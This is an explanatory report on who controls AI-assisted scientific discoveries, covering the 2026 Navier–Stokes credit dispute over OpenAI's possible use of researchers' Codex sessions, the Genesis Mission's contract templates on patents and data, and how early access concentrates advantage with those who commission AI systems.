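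Drug companies sign royalty deals with AI firms that do the discovery work themselves. In January 2024, Isomorphic Labs agreed to look for small-molecule drugs for Eli Lilly and Novartis. Lilly paid $45 million upfront and promised up to $1.7 billion more if the work reached agreed milestones, and Novartis paid $37.5 million and promised up to $1.2 billion. Both also agreed to pay royalties. These deals are weak evidence that the industry would accept royalties for supplying software, because Isomorphic was to deliver molecules, while a company that rents out a general model delivers answers to whatever the customer asks.

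A provider that earned royalties would need to know which discoveries came from its model, so it would probably demand access to laboratory records that a customer paying a flat fee could keep private. But it would be a poor choice to check the data behind a drug, because it would profit if the drug reached the market.

### Showing an idea to get help with it

The economist Kenneth Arrow described the underlying problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer cannot judge what an idea is worth without seeing it, but after seeing it, the buyer no longer needs to pay for it. The inventor must therefore either keep the idea secret and earn nothing from it, or show it to someone who may take it.

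Arrow was writing about people who sell information. A researcher who uses an AI model is buying help, but she also has to choose how much of her idea to reveal. The model can't find the gap in a proof it hasn't been given, so she gets better help by showing more of the idea, but she also exposes more that the supplier could take.

Inventors usually protect an idea by applying for a patent before discussing it, having the other side sign a confidentiality agreement, or revealing only part of it. A mathematician cannot patent a theorem, and the AI provider's own standard terms normally take the place of a negotiated confidentiality agreement. She can still withhold part of her idea, but then she gets help only with the part she reveals.

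Besides the idea itself, a provider could learn from a researcher's sessions which problems she thinks are ready to be solved. The sessions also contain her failed attempts and her corrections of the model's mistakes, which are useful for training because few people publish them. Even learning only that somebody has succeeded is valuable to a competitor, who then knows that the problem can be solved and is worth a large effort.

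AI agents shorten the head start that researchers have on their own unpublished work. A mathematician who described an unfinished proof to a colleague could once expect to stay months ahead, because the colleague had to learn the methods first. A provider with a strong model and thousands of processors might need only days to catch up.

Providers also have good reasons not to take their customers' ideas. They would lose paying customers if anyone caught them, and they could breach their contracts with business customers. One researcher's drafts are also a tiny part of a large model's training data, though this is less reassuring in a narrow field, where her drafts may be among the few texts on the subject. Customers can test very little of this themselves, as a dispute among mathematicians in September 2026 showed.

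### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can have a blowup, in which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. In A and B, the claim to be proved is that no blowup happens in a fluid with no outside force acting on it. In C and D, it is that a blowup can happen in a fluid under a smooth outside force. The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction, and many mathematicians considered a blowup in them a step towards solving the full problem.

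Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, spent about a year working on blowups with an outside force. They described the work as a personal collaboration. It built on published research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. On 15 August they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, but did not publish it immediately.

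OpenAI wrote in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that on 1 September it heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It had been training a new internal model since 28 August and decided to try it on all the open Millennium problems. Nearly 100 agents soon found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and passed useful findings between groups of agents.

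About 10,000 agents produced a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after starting. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Mondaq's *AI, Attribution And A Race To Solve Decades Long Maths Problems* put it at around $22.5 million.

When the two sides spoke on 6 September, Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. By his account, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI's staff told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer.

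Buckmaster also says that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge's name from Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. When the call turned hostile, Bubeck asked why anyone would risk their career over such accusations, a question he later apologised for. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reported both accounts without verifying either.

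Buckmaster and Alpöge published their Euler result on 7 September, together with Buckmaster's account of the calls. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was "not accusing anyone of anything". OpenAI published its proof the next day. It recognised the pair's priority on the Euler problem with an outside force and said it would not claim the prize. Six weeks later, mathematicians still disagreed about whether OpenAI had solved the problem and whether its process amounted to plagiarism, according to The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026).

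### What OpenAI denied

OpenAI said on 8 September that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed "specific user data" to solve the problem. But it added that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely.

De-identifying data means removing whatever reveals who produced it. The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* pointed out that this does not remove the ideas. Taking Buckmaster's name off a proof, for example, would leave the mathematics intact. OpenAI has not made clear how it de-identifies data.

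The company went further a day later. It told The New York Times, as Smithsonian Magazine reported, that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have affected the system, even through training. That period began in early July, so the denial covers the drafts from August, when the pair made their breakthrough, but not the earlier ten months or so of the project, which lasted about a year. The denial also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, though Buckmaster had asked about "our sessions". If Alpöge used his own account, the denial doesn't clearly cover it.

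The two statements can both be true. OpenAI did not explain how it knew, but it may have found that its newest training data stopped before July, or that Buckmaster's recent sessions were not eligible for training, and still have been unable to account for older data.

### How the pair's work could have helped OpenAI

OpenAI says it would not have started on 1 September without the rumour. It is less clear how much OpenAI knew. Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that somebody was passing news of their progress to the company. OpenAI says it learned only on 6 September that the pair had solved the Euler problem and not Navier–Stokes. If so, the rumour prompted OpenAI to try the problem but didn't tell it how to solve it.

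There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI read the drafts. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live access to the web. The agents did have a stored copy of the internet, so they could read papers that were already public.

That copy matters when weighing the best evidence for Buckmaster's side, that the methods look alike. Howlett reported in Scientific American (*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*) that OpenAI's proof of the full problem follows a method similar to the pair's, although Bubeck said OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. Buckmaster thought it very unlikely that a model given only the problem statement would choose the route through an outside force within days. His suspicion is reasonable,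 since hardly anyone else he knew of was working on it.

The resemblance has an innocent explanation, however, since two teams that start from the same published papers may well arrive at similar proofs. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed and published the approach, and OpenAI places its construction in the same line of work in its paper. The official problem also mentions the outside force, and OpenAI says it set separate groups of agents to work on all four versions.

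Training is the hardest possibility to assess, because a model can learn from a text without keeping a copy. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, training slightly adjusts the numbers inside a model and does not store the sentences. Nobody could therefore check for Buckmaster's drafts by looking inside the model. If older drafts were in the training data, they might have made the agents a little quicker to try an outside force, or made no difference.

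The rumour, the published papers and an enormous amount of computing are enough to explain OpenAI's result, judging by the public evidence. Nothing in that evidence shows that the drafts played a part. But almost everything known about the training data comes from OpenAI, and outsiders have had no way to check it.

### What would settle the matter

The easiest fact to establish is which accounts Buckmaster and Alpöge used, since they could publish this without OpenAI's help. The Next Web listed the missing evidence as the products and plans, their eligibility for training, and the agents' logs. If every session ran through the API or a business account, OpenAI's rules kept the drafts out of training by default. Buckmaster has said that he paid a large OpenAI bill from his research funds, but that does not show what kind of account he had.

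Dated prompts would settle a narrower disagreement about which versions of the problem OpenAI started with. Buckmaster says he learned during the calls that OpenAI had started with the version without an outside force. OpenAI says it gave all four versions to separate groups. If the logs show agents working on C and D from the first hours, before any detail of the pair's method could have arrived, Buckmaster's suspicion about the route would be much weaker. If OpenAI added those versions only later in the week, it would have to explain why. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes, so an auditor would need software to search them, but there must be far fewer prompts from people.

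The logs could not show whether the model had learned from the drafts, because any such training would have taken place before the agents started. An independent auditor would have to search the training data for passages from the pair's drafts, with the authors' permission and under a confidentiality agreement. If the search found nothing, that would come close to clearing OpenAI, provided that it also covered rewritten versions of user data and older models whose output went into the new one. If the auditor did find the drafts, it would still be unclear whether they had mattered. OpenAI could train the model again without them to see whether it still solved the problem, but this would be extremely expensive and might still give an uncertain answer.

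A lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over records, but the two mathematicians would have trouble finding a claim to base it on. Im (2026) explains why in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*. The provider writes the terms of service, which may let it use what customers enter. Some courts treat a privacy policy as a notice that creates no contractual duty. Copyright does not protect a method of proof, and trade-secret law may not apply if a court decides that the researcher gave up secrecy by entering the work into the tool. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose privacy promises mislead people, but that would not give the mathematicians credit or damages.

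### Similar complaints

Andreas Thom, who works on group theory at TU Dresden, has made a similar complaint. In the summer OpenAI reported that its Astra model had constructed the first known non-sofic group, an algebraic object that mathematicians had long looked for. Thom had discussed related research in private ChatGPT sessions and asked whether OpenAI had used them. A researcher at the company told him "that did not happen". Thom objected that this did not answer the question about training and called the reply misleading, as Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reported. OpenAI had not responded publicly. As in Buckmaster's case, OpenAI's first answer addressed whether anyone had looked at the sessions, but not whether they had been used for training.

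Anthropic faces a dispute of its own. On 23 September 2026 it said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Dated notebooks, samples and genetic sequences could establish whether the Copenhagen group found the system first, whatever Claude did. Whether Anthropic's result drew on what the group had told Claude is a separate question. The group says it shared its findings with Claude, but that does not show that Anthropic's project used them, because a model does not normally have access to one customer's conversation while it works for someone else. The findings could have reached the project through training or through a person who read the conversation, and only the group's account settings and Anthropic's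 records could show whether they did.

### Keeping ideas to oneself

Buckmaster still uses AI tools but no longer enters ideas he considers original, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*. One would expect this from Arrow's argument. Withholding those ideas protects him, but he loses the tools' help where it might be most useful.

Researchers can take the less drastic step of putting the whole team on a business account that excludes their data from training, or of running a model with downloadable weights on their own machines for the most sensitive work. Mondaq's lawyers advise teams to record from the first day who defined the problem, who made the important decisions and who checked the AI's output. A team could use such a record to show that it had an idea before its provider did, but not that the provider took it.

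None of this helps when somebody else enters the idea into a chatbot. Buckmaster pointed out that members of funding panels have to summarise the proposals they review and may use a language model to do it. If a reviewer uses a personal account, the applicant's plan could end up in the provider's training data even if she never entered it herself.

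## Public programmes: the contract terms of the Genesis Mission

The US government, not the AI provider, writes the contract terms for the Genesis Mission. It has published its templates, so outsiders can read in advance who is supposed to control the results.

President Trump launched the mission in November 2025 with Executive Order 14363 (White House, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). In July 2026, its participants included 157 companies and 142 universities (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). By 8 October 2026, the mission had grown to 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

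In the order, Trump told the Secretary of Energy to establish "clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization" of whatever the mission produces, including "innovations arising from AI-directed experiments". He set deadlines for many other tasks, such as 60 days for a list of scientific challenges and 270 days for a first demonstration of the platform, but none for these policies.

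The Department of Energy published detailed terms on 2 July 2026 in its *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). These are drafts for negotiation, and a signed contract may differ.

### How the contracts fit together

Each project leader outside the national laboratories, called the awardee, signs an "other transaction" agreement with the department, a flexible contract exempt from many of the rules for ordinary grants and purchases. The agreement comes with a schedule of what the team must deliver, a patent appendix, and a data appendix, which has an open and a proprietary version.

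The partners then sign a Project Agreement among themselves, normally within 30 days. For work with a national laboratory, the department prefers its own template, the Bridge Agreement. The partners may add a Data Use Agreement to it.

If the documents conflict, the schedule of deliverables takes precedence, then the data appendix, and last the patent appendix, although universities are used to negotiating hard over patents.

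### Patents

The awardee may keep title to every "subject invention", an invention its people conceived or first made to work during the project. It must report the invention to the department within two months of the inventor's written report, decide within two years whether to keep title, and file for a patent within a year after that. The department can take title if the awardee misses these deadlines.

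In return, the government gets a licence that the awardee can never withdraw. The licence is "paid-up", meaning the government owes no royalties. It lets the government, or a contractor working for it, use the invention anywhere in the world, but does not let the contractor sell the invention to private customers.

The department has added a sentence for AI, under which the licence "specifically extends" to use within the American science cloud, the mission's shared platform, and to developing and distributing scientific AI models. This would hardly affect a patent on a battery material, but it could matter a great deal to someone who patents a method of training models, because the department could run the method for every team on the platform without paying. It is unclear whether a company may rely on this licence when it uses the platform for its own commercial research, since the rest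 of the licence covers only work for the government.

*March-in rights* let the government make a patent owner license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms. The department may do this if the owner is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into use, health or safety needs go unmet, the owner fails to meet federal requirements for public use, or an exclusive licensee breaks its promise to manufacture in the United States. Congress created the power in 1980, and no agency used it for more than forty years. Patent owners therefore have little reason to fear it, though it may make them more willing to negotiate.

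The manufacturing condition is probably the more serious constraint. Under the usual federal rule, only a company with an exclusive right to use or sell the invention in the United States has to manufacture there. The Department of Energy applies the condition to every product that contains the invention or is made using it, whoever the manufacturer is. An awardee can get a waiver by showing, with figures, that US manufacture is not commercially feasible. If an awardee breaches the condition, the department can demand title to all the inventions from the project without compensation, and the awardee can lose even the right to use them.

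None of these terms deals with an invention that an AI system conceived. The patent appendix covers only inventions that are or may be patentable, and under US law an invention that no human conceived is not patentable. The government's licence, march-in rights and the manufacturing rule would then arguably not apply, and only the data terms would determine who controls the result. This gap is surprising because Trump's order specifically mentioned AI-directed experiments.

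### Open and proprietary data

Under the open clause, the government gets *unlimited rights* in all data the awardee delivers. It may use the data for any purpose, publish them, and let anyone else do the same. The awardee may still claim copyright. The department encourages the awardee to publish but does not require it. The awardee needs the department's approval for any press release about the work.

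The open clause gives the government rights only in data that are "delivered", not in data that stay on the university's own computers. Its rights therefore depend heavily on the schedule of deliverables. If the schedule lists "measurements of successful samples", the government has no claim under this clause to data on failed samples.

The proprietary clause lets the awardee put a notice on the data that the team prepares and the data from building its model. While the notice is in force, the government may use the data internally and show them to its laboratories in confidence, but may not publish them. The sample leaves the length of protection blank. Fermilab's *Clause H.46* (2026), which sets the matching terms for that national laboratory and its subcontractors, allows up to five years from when the team first produces the data, unless the department authorises more. When the period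 ends, the government has unlimited rights, as under the open clause.

Trade secrets that a company developed earlier with its own money get longer protection. The government may not disclose them without permission to anyone outside the government except its contractors and evaluators, and this restriction has no end date.

The awardee may not put the five-year notice on the summary report, general performance results that demonstrate a breakthrough, general data on progress towards the department's targets, or research data that appear in publications. The public could therefore learn, for example, that a model predicts battery life with 95 percent accuracy, but not see the test data behind that figure for years.

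The proprietary clause also requires the awardee to get the department's written approval before giving non-public data or patent rights to an organisation under the control of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or Belarus. This requirement has no time limit. For two years after the agreement ends, the awardee also needs approval for organisations under any other foreign control. The wording includes a foreign "interest", so a transfer to an American start-up with a Canadian investor might need approval too.

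However, the awardee may release its data to everyone under an open-source licence. A university could therefore publish its measurements online, where foreign competitors could use them, but could not privately send them to a laboratory in Toronto that had offered to check them. The rule makes some sense as a way to keep a commercial lead in the United States, since nobody gains a private advantage from data that everyone has. But it is awkward for a scientist who wants a confidential second opinion from abroad before publishing.

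### Who owns the model, the prompts and the outputs

The department's term *AI Artifact* covers nearly everything in an AI project, including the datasets, code, models with their weights, prompts, outputs, documentation, test suites and synthetic data that the partners create, use or improve. The failed compounds and logs that older research contracts tend to leave out are therefore mostly covered, as outputs, prompts or datasets.

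The main agreement defines these things but leaves their allocation between the partners to the Project Agreement. The Bridge template, in turn, mostly refers each partner back to its own funding contract, which for the awardee is the main agreement. For a model that both partners built, these references would be circular. The partners can avoid this by signing the Data Use Agreement or using the open version of the Bridge.

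Under the Data Use Agreement, each partner owns what it develops alone, and the partners jointly own what they develop together. The template offers three choices for a *fine-tuned* model, which is an existing model that someone has trained further on the project's data:

- the partner that did the training owns the new weights, but the licence of the original model still applies;
- the partners own the new weights jointly;
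- the laboratory owns the architecture and training code, and the other partner owns the weights.

In the split arrangement, neither partner holds a complete model. Hart and Moore argue that two assets which are useless apart should have one owner, and this counts against the arrangement. The template reduces the problem by having both partners license each other, but only for government purposes and for the project itself.

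Who may deploy the model depends on a separate licence, not on ownership. The Department of Energy offers two versions of this licence. In one, the outside partner may deploy the model in the United States, and the laboratory promises not to pass non-public material outside the government for two years. In the other, the department and the laboratory deploy it, and the outside partner may share the material only with its own contractors under a confidentiality agreement. Unlike the laboratory's two-year promise, this restriction has no stated end. A separate line permits release after the protection period, but only "under agreed terms".

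In the open version of the Bridge, the partners and the government get unlimited rights in everything the project generates. The partners also promise to publish the data and the model, including its code and weights, under an open-source licence "once finalized". The template sets no deadline for finalising them. Until they are finalised, every partner can use all the data, but outsiders have to wait for publication.

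Both versions of the Bridge give each partner 30 days to object to the other's planned publication. The publishing partner has to consider the objections but can publish without accepting them. Both versions also state that the laboratory has offered its partner an option to negotiate an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, to the laboratory's own inventions. So even if a project's data is fully open, one company may hold the only commercial licence to a public laboratory's patent in that field.

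### The outside model provider

Awardees get access to commercial models through the mission's platform, and the $2.4 billion in pledged tools and credits should add to what is available. The companies that supply these models do not have to sign any of these agreements. An award to a research partner counts as a subaward, and the department's terms pass down to it. An AI company that only rents its model to a team is a vendor, like a glassware supplier, because buying a service that the project needs does not count as a subaward.

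The Department of Energy deals with vendors indirectly, by placing duties on the research team. Under the Data Use Agreement, the partners may use only services they have approved in advance, and those services must have controls that prevent the provider from keeping the data or training on them. This would settle in advance the question Buckmaster could not get answered about his Codex sessions. But the protection depends on somebody choosing the right settings, and outsiders would still have to trust the provider to respect them.

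The open Bridge has no such rule, understandably, since the partners intend to publish everything anyway. But a provider that trains on the sessions would see the data before the public does, as well as half-formed ideas that the researchers may never publish.

A provider also keeps a good deal of power, through the original licence, over any model that a team fine-tunes from its own. The awardee must still certify in writing that it has sufficient rights to every component of the model it delivers, including pre-trained models, to run it on the American science cloud. The certificate for projects paid by milestone lets the awardee certify this "to its knowledge". The certificate for projects that recover their costs omits this qualification, so a university takes on more risk by signing it.

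The certificate also covers anything the team used to create the model. A laboratory that trained its own program on image descriptions generated by a commercial model would therefore have to consider whether the provider's ban on competing models prevented it from granting the necessary rights.

A team could avoid most of these difficulties by using a model whose weights anyone may download. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the department is developing one, Genesis-Science-1, with the American company Arcee. Whether scientists will accept it in place of the strongest commercial models depends on how good it is.

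### Checking results when the data stay closed

Before the department signs, the awardee must submit a plan for managing and sharing its data. The plan should describe how the team will share data in a way that "enables validation and replication of results". If the team will not share the data, the plan "should describe how results could be validated and replicated".

This is a good question to ask at the start, while the department can still refuse to sign, but the obligation is weak. A team can describe how someone could check its results without giving anyone the means to do it, and the department does not require an independent check. A plan that offered the sealed data to a named outside laboratory would be much more useful than one that mentioned "standard benchmarks", but the department doesn't ask for that in the template.

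The department pays for milestones only after its technical representative has verified them. It aims to accept or reject each deliverable within ten business days. That is long enough to confirm that a model runs and reaches its target on a test set, but few materials scientists could remake and cycle a new battery in that time. The department may also send protected data in confidence to evaluators, who could examine it more closely but could not publish it.

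The contracts do more to preserve evidence than to make it accessible. The Data Use Agreement requires the partners to keep training logs, data histories, model versions and random seeds "sufficient to reproduce results". The main agreement requires the awardee to keep its research records for three years after the final report and allows government auditors to inspect them. Neither requirement covers a vendor's own logs.

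Even under the proprietary clause, outsiders may be able to run a useful test of the finished model, because the sample schedule requires the team to provide it to scientists through the American science cloud. Those scientists could then try it on materials they choose, which nobody outside Isomorphic Labs can do with IsoDDE. The templates do not explain how this fits with the laboratory's promise to keep non-public material inside the government for two years. Perhaps scientists could query the model without downloading its weights.

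### A battery material under both clauses

Suppose a university leads a three-year project that ends in December 2029, with a national laboratory and an AI company as partners. The company fine-tunes its commercial model on the laboratory's old test records. The model proposes 3,000 solid electrolytes, the materials that carry charge inside a battery, and the laboratory makes 60 of them. A chemist at the university alters the best one, and in June 2028 the team measures that her version lasts twice as long as anything on the market. Assume that she alone conceived the final version and that all three partners signed agreements based on the templates.

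The university owns the patent under either clause, even if the data are open. Anyone could read how to make the electrolyte, but a battery manufacturer would still need the university's licence and would have to manufacture in the United States or get a waiver.

| Hypothetical project | Open clause and open Bridge | Proprietary clause and Data Use Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who may make the material | The university, its licensees, and the government for its own purposes | The same, but a foreign-controlled licensee needs approval until December 2031 |
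| Who may see the measurements | The partners and the government at once, everyone else after release | The partners, the government and its laboratories until June 2033, unless the university permits more |
| Who may publish | Any partner, after 30 days for objections | The same, but nobody may reveal another partner's protected data |
| Who may train a model on the data | The partners at once, everyone else after release | The partners, for the project and for their own non-commercial research |
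| Who may have the adapted model | Everyone after release | Depends on the ownership and deployment options the partners chose |

The last two rows matter most to the AI company. Under the open terms, it can train its next commercial model on all 60 sets of measurements months or years before its competitors see them. But it has also promised to publish the adapted weights, which could reveal much of the commercial model they came from. It would probably refuse to sign, or bring a smaller model whose release would do it less harm.

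Under the proprietary terms, the company can keep its weights closed if the partners choose the option that gives the weights to whoever trained the model. Its licence to use the university's measurements covers only "internal, non-commercial R&D". It is unclear whether this would allow a company to train an experimental model on the measurements and sell a model derived from it two years later. The university could hardly prove that this had happened without the company's training records. Before signing, it should ask for the right to inspect those records.

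If the company had only rented out its model, the approved-services rule would stop it from keeping any of the data or training on it. An AI company that wants to learn from public research therefore does better as a partner than as a vendor, though it must then accept the department's terms.

Suppose instead that the chemist had changed nothing and the model's own proposal had worked. There might be no valid patent. Under the open terms, any manufacturer could use the material as soon as the partners released the recipe, with no obligation to build its factory in the United States. Under the proprietary terms, the partners could keep the recipe secret, but if they had delivered it to the department, the government could publish it in June 2033, so the partners would have a strong reason to deliver as little as the schedule allowed.

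An independent battery laboratory could make the chemist's electrolyte from the published patent application without seeing the team's data. But to check whether the model is good at proposing electrolytes, the laboratory would need the results for the other 59 samples, and under the proprietary clause it might not get them until 2033.

### Paying for secrecy

The department has long had a simpler rule at its user facilities, the X-ray sources, supercomputers and other large machines that it opens to outside scientists. They use the machines free of charge if they intend to publish their results, and pay the full cost if they want to keep the results proprietary.

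Genesis does not charge for secrecy in this way. A project may have to contribute some of its own money, but the sample agreements do not charge it more for choosing the proprietary clause. The battery team could keep its measurements confidential for five years while the public paid for much of the work. In exchange, the government can use the data internally from the start and, when the five years end, publish what it has received.

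The older rule gives researchers a clearer reason to publish, since they can see what secrecy will cost them. It would suit Genesis less well, because companies also bring data and models they developed with their own money, and some would stay away if they had to either publish everything or pay the full cost. A compromise would be to charge for each year of protection. Teams that needed five years would still pay, but the charge might deter those that request protection out of habit.

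Europe's public supercomputers follow a similar rule, with a concession for small firms. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys and runs these machines for the European Union and its member states. Under its 2021 regulation, the EU's share of the computing time is free for public researchers and for companies working on research funded by the EU's main programmes. Small and medium-sized firms may also get free time for private innovation, where appropriate. Other commercial users pay, and they may use no more than a fifth of the EU's time. A small battery company in Lyon might therefore run its confidential simulations for free, while a similar company in Chicago would pay the full cost at a US user facility.

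## How advantage gathers with those who commission the systems

The Genesis contracts cover research that the government pays for. An AI company that runs its own model on its own questions signs no such contract, and it decides when anyone else gets the model or the results. The *exclusive window* is the time during which only the commissioner and its chosen partners can use a capability or a result. How much a window of a few months matters depends on what the commissioner can do in that time, and on whether the gains help it stay ahead once everybody has access.

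### Choosing the questions

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026) presents results produced by an internal model that the company has not released. According to Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. A mathematician whose problem was not among the 4,000 could not try it on the model herself, because she had no access.

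Those who commission AI systems have reasons to prefer some research questions to others. A company that sells AI models gains publicity by solving a famous problem, and a drug company gains from finding a molecule it can patent. Neither gains much from studying a disease whose patients cannot pay for treatment, or from carefully checking someone else's result.

A large study suggests that AI affects what scientists work on, though perhaps not because of who pays. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether its authors had used AI, and tested it against the judgement of twelve experts. The model classified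 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent of the total, as using AI.

A second model placed each paper in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. The researchers drew batches of papers from each field and measured how widely each batch spread. The median spread was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers citing the same earlier work were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another if that work used AI, which suggests that many people were working around the same popular result without building on each other's work.

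Individual scientists still have good reason to use AI. Scientists who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. This may be partly because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. The researchers found that the gap persisted when they compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

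The narrowing is small, and most of the data predate large language models. Hao and colleagues also found that the use of AI on a topic was almost unrelated to how much priority funders gave it, which counts against blaming commissioners for the narrowing. The amount of available data seemed to matter far more. If so, whoever owns a large dataset has more influence over which questions AI can help with than whoever pays for the computing. A pharmaceutical company with millions of private test results would have both kinds of influence.

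### Using a system before others can

On 1 September, OpenAI set an internal model to work on the Millennium problems. The company still had not released the model at the end of October, so for two months nobody else could choose a problem for it without OpenAI's agreement. Google DeepMind has also built a system for mathematicians, called AI co-mathematician. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, listed that system as unreleased in May.

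Two months is a long time for research that needs only computers, enough for 16 consecutive attempts as long as OpenAI's 88-hour Navier–Stokes run.

National laboratories with early access to Google DeepMind's tools share some of the company's head start, while a university chemist working on the same material has to compete without the tools. Selective access can also help protect computer networks. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that defenders can use the most capable closed models to prepare before attackers get similar abilities from models anyone can download. Only defenders with access can prepare this way, so a company's choice of partners also determines which networks get that protection early.

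### Seeing the results first

Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reported that OpenAI announced more results in late October and tried three ways of releasing them. OpenAI published the mathematics for anyone to explain. It published the computer science too, but also asked a group of outside experts to explain it. It left the release of the physics to the committee examining the Yang–Mills proof.

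OpenAI said it would not seek academic credit for its model's discoveries. The experts it invites to explain them get credit for what they write. That is generous to those experts, but the company decides whom to invite, and an invitation to be the first to explain a major result can make a young researcher's career.

Early knowledge of a result can be worth money even if the finder never owns it. One of the October papers claims to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that certain computing problems have no fast solution and that hundreds of other papers rely on. If the disproof is right, better algorithms may exist for problems in databases and computational biology, and anyone who knew this early could start looking for them while competitors still thought the search hopeless. OpenAI published the paper when it announced the result, which ended that advantage. In the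 physics case, however, the selected experts had weeks to look for further consequences while other physicists had only the announcement.

### Keeping the failures and logs

Suppose a company's model proposes 1,000 catalysts and its laboratory finds that 20 of them work. If the company publishes only the 20, a competitor can copy them but can't see how they differ from the 980 that failed. The company can train its next model on all 1,000 results. If 4 percent of that model's proposals work, the company needs half as many experiments for each success, and the competitor has to repeat the failed experiments to catch up.

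OpenAI is in a similar position with its mathematical problems. It has the model's attempts at all 4,000, while outsiders have only the selection it published. Failed proofs are useful for training if somebody has marked where they fail, because a model can then learn to abandon a bad approach sooner. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has trained on these attempts, though it would be surprising if it ignored them.

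A failed experiment usually takes more time and money to repeat than a failed proof. A mathematics team with a good model can generate thousands of failed arguments of its own in an afternoon. A chemist who wants to know whether a catalyst decays after six months has to wait six months, unless the owner of an earlier test's records shares them. Private records of failures are therefore a longer-lasting advantage in laboratory science than in mathematics.

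### Spending the gains on computing power

A company can spend what it earns from its lead on more computing power, which may help it build the next model before anyone else. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That is growth of about 55 percent a year.

Universities cannot keep up with industry in building the largest AI models. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that industry's share of these models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021.

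Very little of the money for data centres comes from scientific discoveries, however. The cloud companies earn it from cloud services, advertising and software, and AI developers also raise a lot from investors. A famous proof may help a company raise capital, but scientific results still do little to fund new data centres directly. They would contribute much more if AI companies earned large royalties on drugs. OpenAI has discussed taking such royalties but said it was not yet doing so.

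The shortage of computing power also makes exclusive research costly for the leading company, because it cannot rent out the processors it reserves for its own mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that demand for model output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

### A simple model of the gap

Let G be the leader's lead over everyone else, measured on any suitable scale. Each year the lead grows by a fraction *a* because the leader reinvests its gains, and shrinks by a fraction *d* because knowledge and tools spread, which economists call diffusion. Then

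next year's gap = (1 + a − d) × this year's gap.

The gap grows without limit if *a* is larger than *d*, and shrinks towards zero if *d* is larger. The table starts from a gap of 100 and uses invented values.

| Illustrative example | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.3, d = 0.2 | 110 | 133 | 161 | 259 |
| a = 0.3, d = 0.6 | 70 | 34 | 17 | 3 |

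The two rows have the same reinvestment and differ only in the speed of diffusion. The leader partly controls that speed because it decides when to release a model and whether to publish its methods.

The model omits new leads that do not depend on the old one, such as those that come from a clever idea or a new dataset. Suppose these add 10 to the leader's gap every year. With a = 0.3 and d = 0.6, the gap settles at 10 ÷ (0.6 − 0.3), or about 33. The leader remains ahead even though everyone else soon copies each advance.

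The gap between closed models and *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, looks rather like that. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and would be six if the open model had to have the higher estimated score. The average gap on Epoch's index, which combines many tests, was 8 points.

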